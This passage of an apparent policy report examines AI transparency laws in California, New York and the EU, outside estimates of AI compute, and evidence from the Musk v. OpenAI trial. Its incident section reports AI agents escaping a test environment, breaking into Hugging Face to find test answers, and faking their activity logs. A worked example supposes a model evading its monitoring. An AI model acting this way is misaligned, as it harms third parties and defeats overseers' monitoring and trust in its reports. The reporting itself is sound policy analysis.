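The revenue threshold can miss large AGI programmes. Suppose a start-up raises $10 billion, spends it all on training and sells nothing. It would not have to publish a framework or file anything about internal use. It would have to report critical incidents, but it would not be fined for failing to, because the law's fines apply only to large frontier developers. Two earlier bills used training costs instead of revenue. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, and the first version of New York's law both set the figure at $100 million, and either would have covered this start-up. According to an analysis by the California Assembly's privacy committee, SB 53's revenue threshold, originally $100 million,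 was meant to spare smaller start-ups.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that the amended law's compute and revenue thresholds match those in California's SB 53.

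The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies most of SB 53 but is stricter in several places:

- Companies have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when they have good reason to believe that one has happened.
- A company that doesn't want to report on internal use every three months needs the state's agreement to another schedule. In California the company can pick any reasonable schedule itself.
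- Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original figures were $10 million and $30 million, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.
- A new office in the state's financial regulator will enforce the law and can write further rules, including new reporting requirements.

New York will also require each large developer to disclose its owners. A privately held company must name everyone with a stake of 5% or more, while a listed company must name only an owner with at least half. OpenAI's filing would be one of the few official records of its ownership. The office must publish a list of the companies that file, but it is unclear from the Act whether the list will include the owners' names.

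Illinois has passed a similar law, which makes three states by the count of AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models (roughly what American laws call foundation models) regardless of the developer's revenue. Its strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the European Commission describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will.

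Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documents about how they trained and tested each model, and to give them to the Commission's AI Office on request. These documents must include the number of parameters, the training compute and the energy used. Most companies in Stanford's transparency index withheld this kind of information. The Act requires European officials to keep trade secrets confidential, and entitles the public only to a summary of the material used for training.

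The EU AI Act requires the maker of a model with systemic risk to test it, reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out how to do this. A company that doesn't sign the Code must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. Signatories to the Code's safety chapter send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each such model by the time they release it. They have to publish summaries of these documents only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

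The European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. Its *Article 101* gives the maximum as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can fine a company just for failing to hand over documents. For Anthropic, 3% of 2025 revenue is about $138 million. A fine imposed in 2027 could exceed $1 billion, because the company's revenue reached $33.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Since the European maximum rises with revenue, a fine can hurt a company of any size, while California's fixed maximum deters companies less as they grow.

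### The lost federal rule

The US federal government briefly required reports on large AI training runs and computing clusters. President Joe Biden imposed the rule in an October 2023 executive order that relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about any training they were doing or planning above 10²⁶ operations, how they protected the resulting weights, and how the models did in safety tests. Anyone with a computing cluster that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second had to report its location and total computing power. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days.

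Neither duty depended on a company's revenue or on whether it released the model. The reports were not for the public, but officials would have known about a large training run before it finished. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular quarterly reports in September 2024 but never completed it. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. The San Francisco news site Mission Local noted in its article on SB 53 that the United States still has no comprehensive federal law on AI. A newer federal framework for testing models is unpublished.

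Some federal politicians have also tried to stop the states from regulating AI themselves. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, which IAPP described as relying on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the order's effect depends on the courts and on whether states give in. A year later, White wrote in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Congress still seemed unable to compromise on national rules. If Congress does pass a law that overrides California's SB 53, SB 53 gives way under its own terms.

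### What companies have published and filed

SB 53's public documents are the frameworks and the release reports. It is hard to tell how much the law has added to them, because the largest developers were already publishing both. The legislature acknowledged this in the law, which lets a company put the required facts in its system card, the long document on tests and risks that many laboratories issue with a new model. The main change is that a company can no longer legally skip the report. Meta, which published no technical report for Llama 4, would break the law if it released a covered model today without any report on its risks. But the required report is much less detailed than a technical report, and could omit the model's size, cost, training data and compute.

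Under SB 53, companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years. There appears to be no public count of these redactions. Even a full count would understate how much companies withhold, because the law mostly requires summaries, and a company can leave information out of a summary without saying so.

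The public can't read the confidential filings that companies send to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which are exempt from the state's public records law. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the portal companies use to submit them. The office must produce its first annual report on January 1, 2027, with anonymised, combined information about incidents. It doesn't have to reveal how many summaries about internal use it received, or which companies sent them.

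Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Before the law took effect, Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

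The Midas Project, an outside group, made the first public accusation in February 2026. OpenAI had rated its GPT-5.3-Codex model a high cybersecurity risk, and its framework called for special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said the company had released the model without those safeguards. Fortune reported that OpenAI disputed the group's reading of the framework. The dispute shows how SB 53 can produce evidence, since an outsider could compare OpenAI's published promises with its published assessment of the model. But OpenAI had written the promises itself, loosely enough for the two sides to disagree about what they meant. No company appears to have paid a fine under SB 53 so far.

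### A break-in that was not reportable

In July 2026 agents built on two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to the test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines whether OpenAI had to report this under state law. California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories. Three of them require death, injury or a catastrophe, and nobody was hurt.

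The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived their developer in this way. It was also arguable that this happened outside such a test, because the test was meant to measure hacking skill and not to provoke an attack on a real company. They considered the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet, since the damage was small.

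Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". METR published its investigation later that month. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes the case for deception much stronger than it looked in July. SB 53 treats a cyberattack without human oversight as one of three kinds of potentially catastrophic conduct. The break-in fits that description but was far too small to count as catastrophic, and the law leaves open whether a small attack can be evidence that the risk of a large one has increased.

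A report to the state would have contained little information. It must include the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena list other details that would help someone judge the danger, such as how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had and how quickly OpenAI noticed. The public learned of the break-in when Hugging Face announced it on July 16, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible.

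OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law, which it had previously fought, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It may have changed its mind about the danger, and it may also have preferred rules that bind its competitors over making another round of disclosures alone. The state pursued the matter without relying on SB 53's reporting system. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation, and in November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported.

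### Models used only inside the company

Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, warned about internal deployment in its 2025 report *AI Behind Closed Doors*. A company may keep its best model internal for months while its staff use it to help build the next one. Outsiders could then be unaware of much of the company's progress and of any problems it has controlling its models. Apollo proposed that companies share information about this internal use with selected government officials.

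SB 53 and the RAISE Act define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company that keeps a model to itself therefore never has to publish a release report about it. It must still submit a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but if it makes no assessment, it has nothing to summarise. The company's framework narrows this gap somewhat, because it must explain how the company assesses and manages the risks of internal use, and the company must follow it. But neither state sets a minimum for how thorough or frequent the assessments must be.

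EU law is less clear. The AI Act mainly applies once a developer places a model on the market, and its introduction exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. A developer that builds such a model into a system for its own use may therefore count as having placed the model on the market, even if it has no customers.

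Even under that reading, a company's own use of a model counts only if it takes place in the EU, so the company could avoid coverage by keeping the model away from its European staff. The Act also exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development, as well as testing before any use begins. A model that designs AI experiments might qualify for the research exemption, but one that also writes code for the company's products would not. Apollo Research argued in a legal memorandum that the Act can cover internal deployment, including when people in the EU use an internal system's output. It considered coverage less certain for general-purpose models than for AI systems built from them.

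### Six months of internal use: a worked case

A hypothetical company in San Francisco has several billion dollars of revenue. It trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations that is more capable than anything on sale, but never releases it. Its staff use the model to write code and run experiments from January to June, when a better model replaces it. Nobody is hurt, but the model once tries to get around its monitoring.

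| Fact about the model | The public | California | The EU's AI Office, if the Act applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| That it exists | No | Perhaps, from a summary | Yes |
| How much compute its training took | No | No | Yes, on request |
| How it did in tests for catastrophic risk | No | In summary, if the company assessed internal use | Yes, on request |
| That it tried to evade monitoring | No | Only if this met every part of the definition | Only if this was a serious incident |
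| How much it sped up research | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| What it cost | No | No | No |

The public would see only the company's general framework, including its policy on internal use. If the company were publicly traded, its reported compute spending would include the cost of the model but not show it separately. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk but allows the company to say nothing about this model.

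California would normally receive two summaries in the six months. The law doesn't prescribe their contents, so they might describe the model in detail or discuss the company's internal models as a group. New York would receive nothing about the model if all the work stayed in California, because the RAISE Act covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. The last column of the table would probably be empty too if no one in the EU used the model or its output.

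Nobody outside the company would be entitled to learn what the model had cost or how much it had sped up the company's research, two of the most useful facts about an AGI programme. The federal rule of 2023 would have required the company to tell the Commerce Department that it was training or planning to train such a model, and to share its safety test results. Today everyone depends on what companies choose to disclose. Anthropic published scores for its unreleased models, and OpenAI announced in August that its Astra model, then unreleased, had crossed one of the company's own safety thresholds. Fortune reported that OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra until it had better security.

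### What the companies objected to

The argument over these laws began with SB 1047, which would have gone much further by requiring annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics also disliked its new liability for harm caused by AI and its requirement that cloud companies verify their customers' identities. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical". He vetoed it and commissioned a panel of experts, whose *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, built SB 53 around that report.

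A California Assembly analysis from September 2025 lists TechNet, a technology lobby group, among those that would oppose SB 53 unless legislators amended it, though Assembly staff noted that some groups' positions might not reflect recent amendments. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that industry lobbying had weakened the bill. After the Hugging Face break-in, Wiener argued that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. This is hard to verify because SB 1047 never took effect, but its mandatory audits would at least have given someone outside OpenAI a reason to look at the company's test environment.

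On trade secrets and security, the legislatures gave companies most of what they wanted by allowing redactions in public documents and keeping everything filed with the state secret. SB 53 justifies this secrecy on the grounds that releasing a report could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That is a convincing reason to withhold a description of an unfixed security hole or a method for stealing weights, but a much weaker one for withholding the number of filings the state has received or the fact that a company is using an unreleased model.

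Secrecy can also stop information from reaching officials who could use it. California may share incident reports with the federal government, but the clause that allows this omits the summaries about internal use, which only staff with a specific need to know may see. New York's law allows its office to share both. Arnold and Llerena accept that companies need confidentiality, but point out that a state agency can do little with evidence of a national security threat if it can't share it.

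The other main objection was cost, and the thresholds are the legislators' strongest reply to it. A company with $500 million of revenue can afford to write a few reports, especially if it already writes similar ones voluntarily. A more serious worry is that a company can save money and avoid awkward filings by assessing its models less thoroughly. To prevent this, Arnold and Llerena would set minimum requirements for assessments and require periodic reports, so that companies don't rush them before a release. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that a company that finds a problem isn't singled out for punishment.

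None of this would show whether the reports were true. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but does not expressly allow it to inspect a company's models or question its staff. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) recommends that California build up independent testing and make sure it hears about serious incidents. The paper also warns that the state will have to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which would appear first in models that only the developer's own staff can use.

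## Outside estimates from chips, power and buildings

American disclosure laws don't require companies to report how much compute they use, so outsiders estimate it from chip sales, reported spending, electricity and the buildings that house the chips. Most public estimates come from Epoch AI, which publishes its calculations and error ranges. The industry research firm SemiAnalysis also tracks data centres by satellite, but it sells its model to companies instead of publishing it, according to the Federation of American Scientists article *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

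### Estimating one training run

The usual formula is

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

Peak speed is the maximum number of operations a chip can do each second in theory. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chip reaches in practice, which is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommended in 2022 that estimators assume 30% for large language models. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives a typical range of 30% to 50% for large training runs.

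Researchers use the H100, an Nvidia chip, as their standard unit. Its peak speed is about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second with 16-bit numbers. At 30% utilisation, 100,000 H100s do about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach 10²⁶ operations in 39 days.

If a developer publishes enough detail about a model, researchers can calculate the number of operations used to train it directly. For most language models, this is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens the model was trained on. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²³ operations. Epoch AI prefers this method because it doesn't require guessing utilisation, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter or token counts for their main models.

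Researchers can also estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. They take models whose training compute they know, fit a curve of score against compute for each test, and read off how much compute a model with a given score would have needed. This works only if the model's developer uses compute about as efficiently as the developers of the models used to fit the curves.

Epoch AI grades its estimates by how wrong they might be. It gives a 90% chance that a "confident" estimate is within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. Its figure for GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports about the chips and the training time. A speculative estimate of 10²⁶ operations has a 90% range of about 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁷, which is too wide to establish whether a model is above a legal threshold.

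### From dollars to operations

Cloud companies sell computing by the chip-hour, so a company's spending also indicates how much compute it used. According to the leaked figures for 2025, which fit its audited accounts, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models, including experiments. A rough conversion into operations takes four steps:

1. At $2 an hour, $4.1 billion pays for 2.05 billion H100-hours. The price is close to the $1.95 that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates Anthropic paid in 2024.
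2. At 30% utilisation, an H100 does 1.07 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. The total is therefore 2.2 × 10²⁷ operations.
3. If a tenth of this went to the final training runs of released models, those runs took 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations together.
4. If five models shared that amount equally, each took 4.4 × 10²⁵.

The one-tenth share used in the third step comes from Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, compared with 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, the two Chinese developers that listed in Hong Kong. The rest paid for experiments, artificially generated training data and models that the companies never released.

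The table gives the total for all final runs under different assumptions, with the price still at $2.

| Share spent on experiments and other research | 15% utilisation | 30% utilisation | 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 77% | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 8.4 × 10²⁶ |
| None | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 2.2 × 10²⁷ | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |

Someone who forgot about experiments would use the bottom row and overestimate the final runs by a factor of four to ten. Even without that mistake, the highest estimate in the first two rows is almost eight times the lowest. If the price could be anywhere from $1.50 to $3 an hour, the highest is about fifteen times the lowest.

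Other assumptions could widen it further. An H100's peak speed doubles with 8-bit numbers, which many developers now use. Reinforcement learning keeps chips much less busy than pretraining does, but nobody outside the companies seems to know by how much. The article on final runs assumes 5% to 20% utilisation for reinforcement learning in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. The 10% share is also a share of spending, and because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, final runs probably account for more than 10% of the operations.

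### Counting each company's chips

Chip makers' accounts are a good starting point for estimating how much compute exists. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* describes a database of chip sales that draws on financial reports and company disclosures. For example, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them between July and September 2026, with as much computing power as 2 million H100s. That was twice as much as it had shipped in the previous quarter.

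Nvidia's annual report also mentions "one AI research and deployment company" that accounts for a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI uses the same phrase to describe itself.

A chip that Nvidia has sold may not be running yet. Epoch AI assumes a delay of six weeks to six months, and overheating racks held up many of Nvidia's new chips for months in early 2025. A bigger problem is that the buyer is often not the user. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and they rent much of it to others.

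In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced separate estimates of how much compute five developers use. The estimates cover research, training and serving customers.

| Developer | Compute in December 2025, in H100 equivalents | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own figures for electrical power |
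| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips, and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A memo OpenAI wrote for its investors |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips, and a guess at the laboratory's share |
| SpaceX's AI business | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | Company statements and satellite images |

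OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its total capacity in units of power. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. An H100 with its share of the other equipment needs about 1,450 watts, so 1.9 gigawatts would run 1.3 million of them. Newer chips do more work per watt, so Epoch AI adjusted for the mix of chips Nvidia sold each year and estimated 1.74 million H100 equivalents.

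It then checked this against OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025, which implied 1.64 million. For the end of 2024, the estimate from spending was about a third higher than the estimate from power, so the very close agreement for 2025 was probably partly luck, though the error ranges overlap in both years.

The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. OpenAI's memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less per chip, or the two figures may count different things. Data centres provide some independent support for the memo's figure. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which it built for Anthropic, held chips equivalent to about 470,000 H100s at the end of 2025, and Anthropic was also renting from Google and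 others.

For Google DeepMind, researchers can estimate how many chips the parent company owns but not how many the laboratory gets. Epoch AI put Google's fleet at about 5 million H100 equivalents, of which perhaps 3.4 million were running. Google's finance chief disclosed that about half of the company's machine-learning compute served its cloud business in 2025. But the cloud business sells access to DeepMind's models, so some of that half counts as DeepMind's too. The documentation puts DeepMind's share of the whole fleet at 46%, with a range of about a third to two thirds. The range for 2024 was wider, and the documentation calls it "a fairly unprincipled guess".

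### Data centres from above

A large data centre is easy to tell from a warehouse in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features to look for: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Analysts learn of most sites from news reports, company statements and local records, then buy images to follow construction.

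Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so analysts can estimate a building's power capacity from its cooling equipment. They count the cooling units, estimate each unit's capacity from the number and size of its fans, and convert the total into IT power, the power available to the computing equipment alone. A building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these figures, analysts calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit document implied.

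American data centres normally need an air quality permit to run their diesel backup generators. The permit application is useful because it may list every generator, the owner and the number of planned buildings. Grid operators also sometimes announce large new customers. For a site that Oracle runs for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources on power, which gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and it settled on 147.

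According to the group's own analysis, its estimates of a site's IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time. The group adjusted its cooling model to fit some of the sites it later used to measure the errors, so the errors at new sites could be larger. It can also misidentify equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook one type of cooling for another and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Some of Amazon's buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of chips.

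The database now covers 96 sites with a total of 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. Epoch AI lists New Carlisle as the largest by power, at 1,037 megawatts, followed by SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis at 946 and Abilene at 824. Colossus 2 is the largest by computing power, with the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s against about 820,000 at New Carlisle, because the Amazon chips there do less computing per watt. Experts disagree about such rankings. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI has New Carlisle reaching one gigawatt first, while SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth.

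These sites hold an estimated 46% of the world's working AI compute, though the share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%. Much of the rest is probably in data centres below 100 megawatts, which attract less attention, and in countries that publish fewer permits. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so the biggest projects are becoming easier to find.

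### Anthropic's correction

Outsiders rarely learn whether their estimates of training compute were right. On December 4, 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. He wrote that public estimates had typically been too high. Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN pointed out on LessWrong (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

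Vladimir Nesov, who had been estimating the size of Anthropic's models for some time, replied there and explained what he had got wrong. He had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ training operations for the company's Opus 4 models, using the formula of six times active parameters (those a model uses for any given token) times training tokens. He had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each parameter. He had inferred too large a model from Anthropic's prices and profit margins, partly because he had assumed that its chips were busier than they probably were. He now guesses 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each, which gives about 7 × 10²⁵ operations.

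Together, the two changes reduce the answer by a factor of four, though neither looks large. His new figures are still guesses, and he chose them to fit Anthropic's announcement.

The correction is imprecise because Anthropic did not give a figure for each model, and "most" allows for some above 10²⁶. Nesov thought that the larger Fable and Mythos models probably exceeded that. Epoch AI had estimated that xAI's Grok 3 became the first model to pass 10²⁶ in February 2025, and had projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Anthropic's statement makes that projection look high but doesn't disprove it, because the statement covers only one company.

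A company might want to seem smaller than it is to stay below a legal threshold, but Anthropic proposed in June that the threshold for large developers be lowered to 10²⁵ FLOPs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. He also acknowledged that publishing the information would hurt Anthropic competitively. The disclosure is therefore fairly credible, even though outsiders can't check it.

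It also fits the rough conversion from dollars, which put an average model at 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations. People could have estimated Anthropic's spending correctly and still been badly wrong about its models. At the same price and utilisation, the $18.8 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first nine months of 2026 would buy about 10²⁸ operations. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would use 1% of that, leaving the rest for other research and serving customers.

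### Better algorithms

McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Algorithmic progress means anything that lets a developer reach the same capability with less training compute, such as a better model design or training method. It makes test scores a poorer guide to how much compute a developer used, because this year's models need less compute than last year's to get the same score.

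Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests to put all the models on a single scale of capability, *C*. They then related capability to training compute, *F*, with the equation

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*.

Here *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. To find *k*, they needed models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way, and Meta's Llama models were the only ones with enough data. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed level of capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

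e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train this year could be matched next year with about 1.7 × 10²⁵. An outsider who compared a new model only with year-old ones would overestimate its compute sixfold. The error would be larger for a developer with better algorithms than its rivals. McCandlish believes that Anthropic has this advantage, though he can't see other developers' data.

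Correcting for this is difficult because the factor of six is so uncertain. The estimates ranged from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. Much of the uncertainty comes from *k*. Its value for Llama 3.1 was lower than for the two earlier families and implied a twentyfold gain each year. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of that result but had no strong reason to exclude it. They also had to assume that algorithms improve at the same rate for small and large training runs. Their data end in 2025, before the faster progress that Anthropic and METR reported in 2026.

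Outsiders could use the same scale of capability to notice when AI progress speeds up. In simulations, this method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations in which the pace had not changed. It works only for models that outsiders have been able to test.

### What a building can't reveal

Outsiders can estimate the physical side of an AGI programme fairly well. They can often find a large site and estimate its power to within a factor of 1.4. If a company reports its total power or spending, they can estimate how many chips it has to within a factor of about 1.5. Buildings and substations are hard to hide, and utilities, suppliers and local officials keep records of them.

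Outsiders know much less about what happens inside data centres. SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre served its own AI business until May 2026, when Anthropic agreed to rent all of it. The deal covered more than 220,000 chips, but the buildings, cooling and power supply could have looked the same from above throughout. Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a site may not identify who uses it, because rental agreements are often secret.

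A large site also has enough computing power to finish a training run quickly. At 30% utilisation, Colossus 2 could do 10²⁶ operations in about three and a half days, and outsiders couldn't tell from its size or electricity bill whether it had done such a run.

Spending affects how visible a programme is, but the correction suggests that a capable model may need a smaller site than people thought. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so $1 billion would pay for 26 megawatts. A site of that size is well within the range that Epoch's searches are most likely to miss. It could hold the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s, which would take five months to do 10²⁶ operations. The owner would still need compute for experiments, unless it could learn what works from other developers.

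Unreleased models are the hardest to assess. Outsiders could not have used estimates of chips or power to work out the capability scores of the three internal models that Anthropic disclosed in December.

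## Court records, former employees and incident reports

Outsiders have learned what people inside AI companies planned, feared or got wrong mainly when a lawsuit exposed old emails, an employee decided to talk, or a company had to explain an accident. This evidence covers matters that outsiders can't learn about from chips, buildings or filings, but it usually arrives late, and much of it comes from people who have fallen out with each other.

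### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued the company, Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of abandoning its charitable purpose and profiting from the change. In an American civil case, each side can make the other hand over relevant documents before trial. Most of these stay confidential, and the public sees only what someone files, shows in court or chooses to publish.

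OpenAI began publishing Musk's old emails within days of the lawsuit. One of them shows the origin of the $1 billion that OpenAI said donors had pledged in 2015. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, according to Fortune (2024), but Musk wanted a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. OpenAI received less than $45 million from him and a little over $90 million from everyone else. The charity's tax returns showed the shortfall, but not Musk's reasons for wanting the larger figure.

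In December 2024 OpenAI (2024) released a larger set of emails about its early plans. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, then its research director, wrote that the company had 55 staff and 600 graphics chips. He wanted 5,000 chips as soon as possible, for at most $12 million plus $5 million to $6 million in running costs over the next year. He believed that AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025 alone, although that also paid for serving customers. Sutskever also estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 chips and Facebook's laboratory 15,000 to 20,000. These were a competitor's guesses about companies outside the lawsuit, so nobody had much reason to check them in court.

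Some of the emails would have helped anyone trying to count AGI projects at the time. In January 2018 Brockman hoped to have 900 staff by the end of 2020. He also mentioned that OpenAI didn't encourage its researchers to write papers, which were among the first places GCRI looked when it did its surveys. In July 2017, after Musk sent him a news article about China's AI plans, Brockman had listed three stages for OpenAI: a non-profit until the end of that year, then a for-profit company working on AI and hardware, and then a "government project", with question marks for the date. This shows that a founder was thinking about state involvement in 2017, though one line in an email is hardly a plan.

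The founders fell out over who would control the company. In September 2017, Musk proposed board rules under which he would "unequivocally have initial control", and his wealth manager registered a for-profit company for the purpose. According to Local News Matters, Brockman testified that he and Sutskever had suggested giving Musk a bare majority of the shares and taking 11% each. They then had second thoughts and wrote to Musk that his terms could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". In the same email, they told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgment. Musk replied that discussions were over. Investors can read in Anthropic's prospectus who can outvote whom, but they would not learn from any prospectus that a company's founders distrust each other.

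The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Musk testified the for-profit arm was supposed to cease to exist once AGI was "figured out". Altman recalled Musk saying something like "maybe I should pass it to my children" about future control of OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Both men were under oath, but they were describing conversations from years earlier, and each had a lot to gain if the jury believed him.

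The emails are better evidence, because people wrote them at the time and probably didn't expect a lawsuit. But OpenAI chose which ones to post and blacked out parts of them. People also kept some subjects out of writing. In December 2018 Altman offered to talk to Musk about fundraising and hardware, and added that he "would prefer not to put either of those in email".

On May 18 a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and threw the case out, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken a duty to its charity. Musk's lawyer said he would appeal.

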